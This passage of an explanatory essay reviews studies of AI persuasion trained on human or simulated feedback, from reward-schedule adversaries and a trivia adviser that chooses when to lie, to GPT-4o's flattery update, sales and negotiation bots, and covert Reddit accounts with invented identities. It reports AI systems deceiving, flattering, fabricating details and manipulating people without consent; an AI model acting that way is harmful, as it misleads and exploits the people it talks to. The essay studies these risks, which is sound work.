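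GPT-4o sorted 1,919 messages from each model into the eleven techniques, "no strategy" or "other". For Falcon, the number of "other" messages rose from 72 before training to 207 afterwards. The rise could come from a new technique, or from an old one that wasn't among the eleven, such as telling a story. Llama and Qwen showed no such rise, and GPT-4o's own untrained messages included 218 labelled "other". The study doesn't explain what Falcon's 207 "other" messages had in common, but a couple of people could read them all in a day to check.

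### A transfer test with people

Training on simulated listeners can also miss techniques that would work on people. The waiter's price in pennies might not confuse a language model, so training would not reward the trick and it would disappear. Similarly, in Moore and colleagues' policy game, o3 often persuaded people with facts that would almost never have persuaded the rational program.

To find out what carries over, researchers could train a persuader on simulated listeners and then stop changing it. They would randomly assign people to talk to either the trained version or the original, on the same topics and at about the same length. Suppose training had added 12 points to the persuader's effect on simulated listeners. If it added 3 points with people, a quarter of the gain would have transferred. With the same standard deviation and sample-size rule as before, detecting 3 points would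 take

16 × (20 / 3)² ≈ 710 people per group.

That is a small fraction of the 76,977 people in the 2025 political experiments. The researchers would also need to check both versions' claims against a fixed list of evidence, as in the Old Bailey games. Otherwise the trained version might win because people believed claims it had made up. If a gain remained, they could search the transcripts for unfamiliar patterns and test those separately.

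None of these six studies ran such a test with people. Wei and colleagues tried their remedies on a second juror, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and saw similar trade-offs between persuasion and good behaviour. Liu and colleagues tested their persuader on two listeners that were not used in its training. On a subset of the scenarios, it won full acceptance 75% of the time from GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5. But both had the same instructions about when to accept as the training listener, so the listeners differed less than two strangers would.

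Testing on other models is still worthwhile because it can expose a trick that works on only one of them, but it can't rule out a weakness they all share. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them all to follow instructions. If stating a 98% probability of guilt works as a command, it could sway simulated jurors across different models but have no effect on human jurors.

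## What happens when the feedback comes from real people?

Researchers can build a persuader's practice partner from records of human behavior, or use people's reactions as the reward, to keep it from learning tricks that work only on machines.

The clearest case of programs learning to influence people without human examples to copy comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained programs to steer people in three simple games. The programs were not language models and could not write to the players. They controlled only when a choice paid off, the order in which shapes appeared, or how much money players got back. Persuasion works through communication, so this is at best closely related to persuasion.

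### Predict people first, then steer them

The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict people's next choices from their earlier choices and rewards. For the first game, the training data came from 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them. The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary earned a reward whenever the network did what the adversary was meant to make people do. They used the adversary on real people only after training, because training it on them directly would have taken far too long.

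In the first game, players repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. Before each turn, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make players prefer one square, the target, but had to place exactly 25 rewards on each. The 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from someone with no preference.

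Simulated games show that the adversary did this by first rewarding the target turn after turn. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the adversary placed rewards on the other square, where the player would not find them. The researchers call this "burning" the rewards. It rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player there and saved rewards for later. If the player switched squares, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Some players tended to try the other square once and go straight back if it had no reward, so the adversary put a reward there just after they had left.

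Whether or not anyone had used this exact schedule before, people knew its parts. Psychologists call occasional payouts partial reinforcement, and slot machines depend on them. Burning rewards is like a shop putting the form for a refund it has to offer where few customers will look. People had also worked on this game. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced it and launched a competition to find out whether psychological principles or mathematical models of choice were better at influencing players.

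The timing is less familiar, since the adversary hid each reward according to a prediction of what that player would do next. This is close to the third grade of novelty, a new fit between technique and person. The schedule is a good candidate for a new technique, but nobody has shown that it was one, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not compare it with schedules designed by people. It can only work where the persuader controls the rewards.

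The human data clearly mattered. The researchers trained another adversary on a simple textbook learner, which raises its estimate of whichever option has just paid. Against the network that imitated people, this adversary got the target chosen only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the adversary trained on that network. The second figure fell to 70% with real people, so about three quarters of the predicted gain over chance survived:

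(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) ≈ 0.76.

The second game was a test of attention with 350 turns. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and not press it when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. Players made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random and 11.7 when the adversary chose it, a rise of 23%. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people were more likely to slip, but kept them spread out, presumably because a cluster would have made players more careful.

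The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, players received 20 units of money and could give any amount of it to the program. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the program chose how much to give back. One program had learned to earn as much as it could. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Confidence tricksters have long built trust in a similar way, by letting their victims win the first few hands.

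Another program learned to make both sides' total earnings equal. If a player starts with 20 units and hands over 10, the 10 become 30, and returning 10 leaves both sides with 20. This program also repaid generously early on, to encourage players to invest enough for the earnings to balance. The same training method can therefore serve a fair aim.

This kind of steering may be detectable even when nobody has a name for it. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) studied manipulative reward schedules in the first two kinds of game. It found that the schedules changed players' underlying tendencies rather than nudging them one turn at a time, and that 36% of players resisted. The paper proposes fitting a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, then looking for unusual drift in those tendencies. Unlike a fixed list of tactics, this could flag an unfamiliar technique.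 Someone would still have to work out what the technique was, and a conversation is much harder to reduce to such a record.

### An adviser that chose when to be wrong

The next experiment is a little closer to persuasion, because the program gave advice. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had 25 teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After seeing everyone's answers, each student divided influence points among the teammates and the AI. The team scored the points given to whoever was right.

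For ten rounds, the AI answered correctly 75% of the time. After that, without the students knowing, it tried to lower the team's score. The researchers had decided that it would lie by repeating the answer of the team's most accurate member when that person was wrong. The AI used reinforcement learning only to choose when to do this. A lie did more damage if the team trusted the AI, but the team would trust it less afterwards.

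To plan ahead, the AI needed a model of human trust, and the researchers tried two. One came from earlier psychological work and depended on how often the AI had been right (R) and wrong (W):

average trust = (1 + aR) / (2 + aR + bW),

where a and b set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an adviser with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 9/12 = 0.75. Three more mistakes reduce it to 9/15 = 0.60. The other model was a neural network fitted to how students had actually shared out their points.

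Teams scored lower after the attacks began than in their first ten rounds. The drop was statistically significant for the 13 teams facing the AI that used the neural network (p < 0.01), but not for the 12 teams facing the AI that used the formula (p = 0.12). No team kept an honest AI for all 25 rounds, so fatigue might explain part of the drop. Fatigue is less likely to explain the difference between the two attacks, which was also significant.

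Students did learn to give the AI fewer points, but only after it had done most of its harm. The AI's advantage again came from timing, much as double agents pass on true information until a false report is worth the loss of trust. The network may have predicted people better than the formula because it considered the last five rounds, whereas the formula treats a mistake in round 2 the same as one in round 12.

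The attack also significantly lowered the scores of language models such as DeepSeek-R1 when the researchers replayed the games and had the models assign the points. That people and language models share this weakness is encouraging for research with simulated listeners, although the weakness involved keeping track of who had been right rather than responding to words.

### Clicks as a reward

Meta has trained a language model on real people's behaviour at a far larger scale. Advertisers on Facebook can use an AI tool to rewrite their ad text, then choose which versions to run. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a version of this tool trained on clicks.

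The training data came from advertisers who had tested several texts of their own with the same picture and the same audience. Suppose 3.4% of the people who saw one text clicked on the ad, and 2.9% of those who saw another did. The researchers would mark the first text as better. They collected about seven million such pairs and used them to train a reward model that gives each text a score r. According to this model, the chance that text A draws more clicks than text B is

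1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A text that scores 1.5 should therefore beat one that scores 1.0 about 62% of the time.

The reward model picked the better of two unfamiliar texts only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Noise in the click rates probably explains some of the errors. The researchers required at least 2,000 views per text, and at 2,000 views each, the difference between two click rates near 3% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The "better" text in the example above might have had the higher click rate only by chance.

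The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write ads that scored well. The model lost points for length, because it tended to write too much, and for straying too far from how it already wrote. After too many training steps, it began to produce irrelevant or repetitive text that the reward model still scored highly, so the researchers used a second reward model and some human judgements to choose an earlier version.

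For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate selected examples of good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from just under 1% to about 13%.

This is good evidence that learning from human reactions can beat imitation outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than people do, because no group of advertisers had a human copywriter instead. Some of the gain may also have come from running more versions of the ads rather than from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama ran 19.9 versions on average, compared with 16.8 for those without it, and Facebook's system favours the versions that perform best. A click is also a weaker result than a purchase or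 a change of mind.

Jiang and colleagues don't analyse which techniques AdLlama came to use more. The imitation model was trained on examples written to follow instructions such as posing a question, showing empathy or focusing on a selling point. AdLlama might just use the most effective of these techniques more often. Meta could check by having coders compare random samples from the two models and describe the differences without a fixed list of techniques. The experiment produced about 640,000 ad variations, so even a rare technique should appear many times.

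The training also gave AdLlama little chance to find anything new. People wrote all the texts in its reward data, so the reward model had no data on how readers respond to an approach that no advertiser had tried. The penalty for straying from AdLlama's earlier writing discouraged such approaches further. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a later system could learn from the clicks on its own ads over repeated rounds, and might discover new formats by experimenting.

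### Users who rewarded flattery

ChatGPT's users rate its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward when training an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

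This case can't show how much the ratings contributed, because it wasn't an experiment and OpenAI had made several other changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably increased the flattery because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

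Flattery is among the oldest persuasion techniques, but the episode shows why the source of the feedback matters. Flattery backfired on the language models in Ju and colleagues' tests, but real users seem to have rewarded it, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update based on those results, which it now calls the wrong decision. Flattery is a well-known technique and becomes obvious after a few conversations, yet it got through testing because users enjoyed it. An unfamiliar technique that they also enjoyed could get through more easily.

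### Sales and negotiation

A sales chatbot can learn from what customers do, which is a more direct signal than approval. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a sales chatbot from a company that Tannenbaum founded. Javo began as an open-weight language model, which first learned to imitate the seller's side of 4.6 million real conversations. It then learned from 190,000 pairs of replies given at similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one reply came before progress, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. The paired conversations can't match perfectly, so some replies may have come before progress only because the customer was keener.

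From May to September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned visitors to Javo, to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 or to no chatbot. Twenty of the sites also assigned some visitors to their own sales staff. Among people who wrote to a chatbot, the conversion rate (the share who went on to buy, book or become a serious lead) was 21.6% higher for Javo than for GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 chatbot had the same tools as Javo, plus a page of advice from a sales trainer. Conversion rates were about the same for Javo (11.26%) and the human staff (11.20%), but Javo cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for the staff.

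There is also reason for caution about the size of Javo's lead over GPT-5.2. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot, and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2. These figures imply that adding the GPT-5.2 chatbot reduced revenue per visitor by about 6% (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94), which would be a surprisingly large loss when only 8% of visitors wrote to it.

Unlike Meta's researchers, Tannenbaum looked at what the chatbot did differently. The table shows the share of conversations with each of four kinds of sales behaviour.

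| Behaviour | Javo | GPT-5.2 | Human staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about needs before recommending | 82% | 61% | 81% |
| Tied the recommendation to a stated need | 78% | 58% | 72% |
| Resolved an objection | 60% | 39% | 57% |
| Proposed a concrete next step | 88% | 68% | 78% |

Javo sold about as well as the staff and behaved much like them. All four behaviours come from existing work on selling, some of it from the 1980s, so coding for them could not have shown that Javo used anything beyond ordinary sales techniques.

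Javo may also have learned more from imitating sellers than from outcomes. On a test with simulated customers, scored out of 10, the original model got 5.73. Imitating sellers raised this to 6.51, and the rest of the training raised it to 7.01. So about 60% of the improvement came before the model was trained on which replies worked.

Negotiation produces an equally clear result, because the other side either agrees or doesn't. Fliggy, Alibaba's travel company, has an AI agent that phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it in 9,653 real conversations. The agent reached agreement on 25.3% of its requests, compared with 19.3% for the company's older system, and the researchers say human staff do about as well as the agent.

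But the agent's reward came from a model trained on the preferences of staff and annotators, not from the hotel managers' decisions. An AI judge and a set of fixed rules then adjusted the model's score. If the model scored a reply 0.8 and the judge and rules deducted 20 points out of 100, the final reward was 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The agent therefore learned what the staff and annotators thought would persuade a hotel manager.

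The researchers describe some of the agent's tactics as emergent because they were better than the model answers in the training data. In one call to an e-sports hotel, where guests come to play video games, the agent said that several nearby e-sports hotels had already cut their prices. Its training data included a preferred answer that mentioned nearby hotels lowering prices, so pointing to competitors was not new to it. But according to its instructions, the agent knew only the current and target prices, so it had apparently made up the detail about e-sports hotels. The prosecutors trained on Old Bailey cases had similarly learned to invent evidence.

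Programs that learned to bargain without Fliggy's scripts also ended up using familiar methods. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes earlier agents that learned by bargaining with themselves, without using language. These agents beat people by opening with more extreme offers and holding out longer, tactics that human bargainers have long used. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small language models trained on bargaining exercises became firmer but stayed courteous. In a job interview exercise, the share of their messages with phrases such as "final offer" rose from 2% to 43%. The study concludes that imitation can add new behaviour to a model's repertoire, while reinforcement learning selects what is useful from it.

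Fundraising would suit training on feedback from real people, since each donation can serve as a score. So far, most of the evidence is about appeals written by models without this training. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), donors divided a bonus among several appeals, and the AI-written ones received 52.7% of the money donated. A model trained on such donations might do better, but someone would have to check whether it did so by exaggerating the need.

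### Rediscovery and discovery

Flatterers, con artists and sales trainers already knew most of what these systems learned from people. The strongest candidate for a discovery is still the 2020 reward schedule, in which a program learned to hide rewards when a particular player would miss them. Both there and in the trivia adviser's lies, the program used old moves but added a prediction of when a person would be open to them.

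These two programs also had more freedom to experiment than the commercial language models. The adversary in the choice game could try any schedule within its budget, any number of times, on a network that responded roughly as people do. AdLlama and Javo each learned only from a fixed collection of texts or conversations. GPT-4o's users did rate ChatGPT's own replies, but they rated how much they liked them, and they might well have given a thumbs-down to a reply that changed their minds.

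The reward model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments came closer to the right measure because it was trained on how far real listeners' opinions had moved, but it only chose among a persuader's drafts. In a fuller test, the persuader would talk to people, learn from how their opinions changed, and then repeat the process with new people. Any technique that became common only in the later rounds could then go through the searches and trials described earlier.

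## How far would speed and scale carry an advantage outside the laboratory?

A persuader that learned from real people in repeated rounds would need an enormous number of conversations, and software can hold far more of them at once than people can. Its speed lets it write more in a conversation than a person could type, and the champion debaters matched it once researchers took that ability away. It can also find out sooner what works by comparing results across all its conversations.

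Writing faster helps with techniques that people already know, and holding more conversations multiplies the effect of any technique. Only faster learning would help a system find techniques that people have missed.

### How quickly a service could learn

By the sample-size rule used earlier, detecting a 1-point difference between two techniques takes 6,400 listeners per technique if ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, or 12,800 conversations in all. Eighteen canvassers took part in the donation experiment, where conversations typically lasted about ten minutes, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the revised version of their study. If each canvasser held 24 conversations a day, which is about four hours of talking, one comparison would take them

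12,800 / (18 × 24) ≈ 30 days.

A service with a million conversations a day could run

1,000,000 / 12,800 ≈ 78 comparisons a day,

or about 2,300 in the time the canvassers need for one. It would also pay far less for each. At the £140 an hour that the experiment paid, the canvassers' comparison would cost nearly £300,000. At 6 cents per conversation, the reported cost of the sales chatbot Javo, it would cost less than $800.

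Even if none of the candidates was better than the known technique, about two of the 78 would seem better each day by chance. The service could test those again the next day, so false alarms would cause little trouble. A shortage of ideas is a more serious limit. A model can draft thousands of variations on a compliment, but most of them will work equally well.

The calculation also assumes that the service can observe whether minds changed. Researchers pay participants in experiments to rate their opinions before and after, but someone who asks a chatbot about pensions usually leaves without giving a rating. If 1% of users answered a question about their views, a million conversations would produce 10,000 ratings, and a single comparison would take about 31 hours. That is still quick, but the people who answer may respond to persuasion differently from those who don't.

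Sales are easier to observe. A commenter on the forum post *My brush with superhuman persuasion* suggests training an AI on affiliate marketing, in which a company earns a commission when someone it has referred buys something. If 11% of customers normally buy, detecting a rise of one percentage point takes

16 × 0.11 × 0.89 / 0.01² ≈ 15,700 customers per group,

so the service could run about 32 comparisons a day, though the lessons might apply only to selling.

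A service could quickly learn which techniques work immediately, but learning which have lasting effects would take much longer. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a new technique's 1-point advantage faded at the same rate, about 0.15 points would remain. Detecting that would take nearly 570,000 conversations with people who all answered the follow-up, and the results would take months.

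Fast learning doesn't strictly require AI. Political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle and can compare how well different wordings work. But a campaign would struggle to get thousands of volunteers to follow the same ten-step routine in a conversation, then switch them all to a new one the next morning.

### Getting people to listen

Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that persuading people is the easy part. Simon says that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

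Costs support this point about attention. Per conversation, Javo was more than 50 times cheaper than human sales staff. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) included the cost of reaching voters. By Simon's account, it estimated $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign would therefore save only about a quarter to a half per persuaded voter, because it has to pay for voters' attention whether a chatbot or a person talks to them.

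The same limit applies to a new technique. Suppose a campaign contacts a million people, and 1% of them agree to a conversation that shifts their opinion by 12.9 points. The average shift across everyone contacted is 0.129 points. A new technique that added a full point to the shift from each conversation would raise this average to 0.139. Getting 2% of people to talk instead of 1% would double the original average to 0.258. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly observe that, for digital content in general, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness. They also note that it is hard to get unpaid people to talk for 14 minutes, the median conversation length in their opinion experiments.

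But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to one each week, sometimes about politics, and many return often enough for the chatbot to renew small effects before they fade. The argument about attention is therefore a good reason to doubt that a campaign or a fraudster could sway millions of strangers, but a weaker reason to doubt that a chatbot's owner could. The owner is also in the best position to run 78 comparisons a day.

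### Why some people think AI is still below professional level

In an October 2026 article for the research group Forethought, Linch guesses that current AI is somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion very broadly, to include building relationships, holding the attention of large audiences and inventing new ideologies, and counts diplomats and authors as professionals along with salespeople. The guess is therefore consistent with AI having beaten professional canvassers a few months earlier, since a ten-minute text conversation is a small part of what many of the professionals in Linch's comparison do.

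Linch accepts that experiments point to a higher level but considers them contrived. In the donation experiment, for example, people were deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, and their choices may be a poor guide to how they would respond to a request for a monthly gift. Linch also argues that if AI matched professionals, we should see more of its effects in the world, and, with moderate uncertainty, gives this impression more weight than the experiments.

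The impression is weak evidence about skill, because even a brilliant persuader would leave little trace if few people had hired them or nobody would listen. It is better evidence about influence, which depends on skill, reach and how often anyone tries to persuade.

Stafford, the psychologist quoted earlier on the power of facts, thinks the important change is the number of conversations. In *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025), he argues that talking to someone has always been among the most persuasive things a person can do, but until now it has needed a human at the other end. Language models make ordinary conversation available on a large scale. He sees nothing superhuman in what they say, and expects that people persuaded by a model will soon hear from the other side, especially during an election.

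He wrote before AI beat champion debaters, so his judgement of how well models persuade needs revising. His account of the method is better supported, because the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. His argument about the other side also depends on both sides having similar tools. If only one campaign could run a good persuader, or if a chatbot's owner let it argue for only one candidate, voters might not hear an equally strong reply.

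### A secret test on Reddit

The best-known test outside the laboratory is the covert experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on ChangeMyView, the Reddit debating forum, from November 2024 to March 2025. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament, and an account posing as a person posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The three versions of the bot described earlier earned an award for changing the poster's mind with 9% to 18% of their replies, and the version given personal details about the poster did best. About 3% of human replies earned an award, according to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary.

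The researchers also found that accounts that had the personal details did better than 98% of the forum's experts, whom they defined as active users with at least 30 earlier awards.

The human figure comes from the forum's ordinary record, not from a group randomly assigned to answer the same posts. Many forum users probably typed a quick reply, whereas each of the models' replies was chosen over other drafts. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that later disappeared, leaving 478. This could exaggerate the success rate if people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts. But if the three groups were about the same size, the accounts earned roughly 70 awards. Even if we count every missing post as a failure, that is nearly 7% of 1,061, about twice the human rate.

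So the models probably persuaded people better than most of the forum's users did. The experiment provides much less evidence about reach, because everyone who posts on ChangeMyView has asked strangers to argue with them.

The accounts also used false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's moderators released the comments after the experiment became public. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. About 43% claimed an identity, 65% appealed to personal experience and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. In earlier studies of the forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority.

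Burtell and Woodside listed the lack of first-hand experience as one of AI's disadvantages as a persuader, but the models on Reddit made up the experience. Con artists have always done this. Every label that Jaidka and Ahmed used comes from existing research, so their analysis could not have revealed a new technique. It does suggest that the models used known techniques more densely than people do, much as they used more facts in the debates. None of the accounts had to be truthful, so nobody knows how well they would have done without lying.

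### The objections to the experiment

The researchers tried to change people's minds without their consent. The accounts broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, and for some posts the researchers used a model to infer the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Retraction Watch reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Others worried about the forum, which depends on its users believing they are talking to other people.

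The researchers replied that telling users would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first saw no reason to suppress the results, because it considered the risks minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). SWI swissinfo.ch reports that the university's ethics committee also plans to consult online communities before such studies.

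Ethical researchers will therefore find it hard to repeat the experiment, while people with worse motives face no ethics committee. Linch argues that the most worrying persuasion will also be dishonest, so the experiment's dishonesty makes it more realistic. Ethical experiments leave a gap in the evidence, because the more they respect participants by telling them what is going on, the less they resemble a covert campaign.

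### Fraudsters and campaigns

Another covert test lasted a week. Twenty-two people exchanged text messages with two strangers, one a person and the other a chatbot pretending to be one, in an imitation of a scam in which criminals befriend their victims before asking for money. VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* reports that 46% agreed to install an app when the chatbot asked, compared with 18% when the human did. That is 10 people compared with 4, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Participants sent the chatbot about 80% of their messages. It kept the conversation going, remembered what people had told it and seemed interested in them, but used no clever new method. This suggests that patience can win attention as well as persuade.

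Conversations with AI can also lead to political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The petitions covered subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. However, researchers had recruited the participants.

There is less evidence about actual campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes that AI developers have also documented attempts to produce political content on a large scale. These reports don't show how many minds these efforts have changed, and Jaidka and Ahmed point out that some covert efforts never attracted an audience. The UK AI Security Institute,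 which tests advanced models for the British government, also considers the real-world effects uncertain.

Keeping a campaign secret can also make it less persuasive. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can detect and block covert campaigns that use the models on their servers. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* suggests that the people behind such campaigns may therefore prefer smaller models they can run themselves. Smaller models tend to be less persuasive, and campaigns that run their own would lack the millions of conversations that the large companies could learn from.

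### How long a new technique would keep working

If a service found a new technique, its rivals could copy it, since every listener sees the messages and a competitor can pose as a customer. Human rivals might be slow to catch up, because the champion debaters barely improved after studying the AI's replies. A rival with its own language model could instead train it on the transcripts. Once both sides in an election used the technique equally well, much of the advantage would cancel out, though both might still do better than a candidate who lacked it.

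Listeners would also get used to a new technique. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank with each question as people learned to distrust it. A technique would probably lose its effect more slowly if people didn't notice it, or if it relied on good reasons, which remain good after they become familiar.

If techniques do wear out, fast learning becomes more valuable. Suppose that one candidate in 5,000 adds a point, and that familiarity halves its advantage every 90 days. The service with 78 comparisons a day would find one about every 64 days (5,000 / 78). By then the previous one would still have

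0.5^(64/90) ≈ 61%

of its effect, so the service could maintain a lead of about two points. The 18 canvassers would need around 400 years to find even one. These rates are invented, and the service might also wear out its own discoveries. With a million conversations a day, it could talk to every adult in Britain in about two months.

People can also learn to resist before they meet a particular technique. Fan and colleagues tested this with 274 Americans. One group spent about 15 minutes on their tutorial, LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training, while the other watched a video about the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason or recommended a hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial than after the video. Someone with a 50% chance of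 being persuaded would instead have a chance of about 37%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 4% to a 65% reduction in the odds, so the benefit could be very small.

The tutorial made people harder to persuade in all three situations, including the charity appeal, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a possible drawback. Among those who agreed to pay, people who had done the tutorial offered more to the charity than the others did and less to the chatbot that had no good reason for asking, which suggests they hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. But these groups were small, and no real money changed hands.

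LLMimic might help against a new technique because it mostly teaches how a model comes to write what it does. A course on spotting flattery and false urgency would be less useful against a technique nobody had named. The study didn't test this, since its chatbots used familiar techniques. How well participants said they understood AI didn't explain why they resisted, and the researchers didn't check whether the effect lasted beyond the session.

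Labelling messages as AI-written seems to do little to make them less persuasive. Fan and colleagues cite two studies in which persuasive effects persisted despite such labels. Knowing that an AI wrote an argument gives readers no reason to think it is bad, and many people now consult chatbots because they expect good answers. Telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them did weaken its effect in the July 2026 experiment described earlier, so warning people that a message is meant to persuade them may work better than telling them an AI wrote it.

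Stafford expects a broader correction, in which people stop trusting models that lie to them and the models lose their power to persuade. That requires people to notice the lies, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments they mostly didn't. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought it had made things up. But listeners had only one short conversation to judge from, and no one told them afterwards which claims were false. Outside the laboratory, friends, journalists and rival campaigns could tell them, if they saw the conversation.
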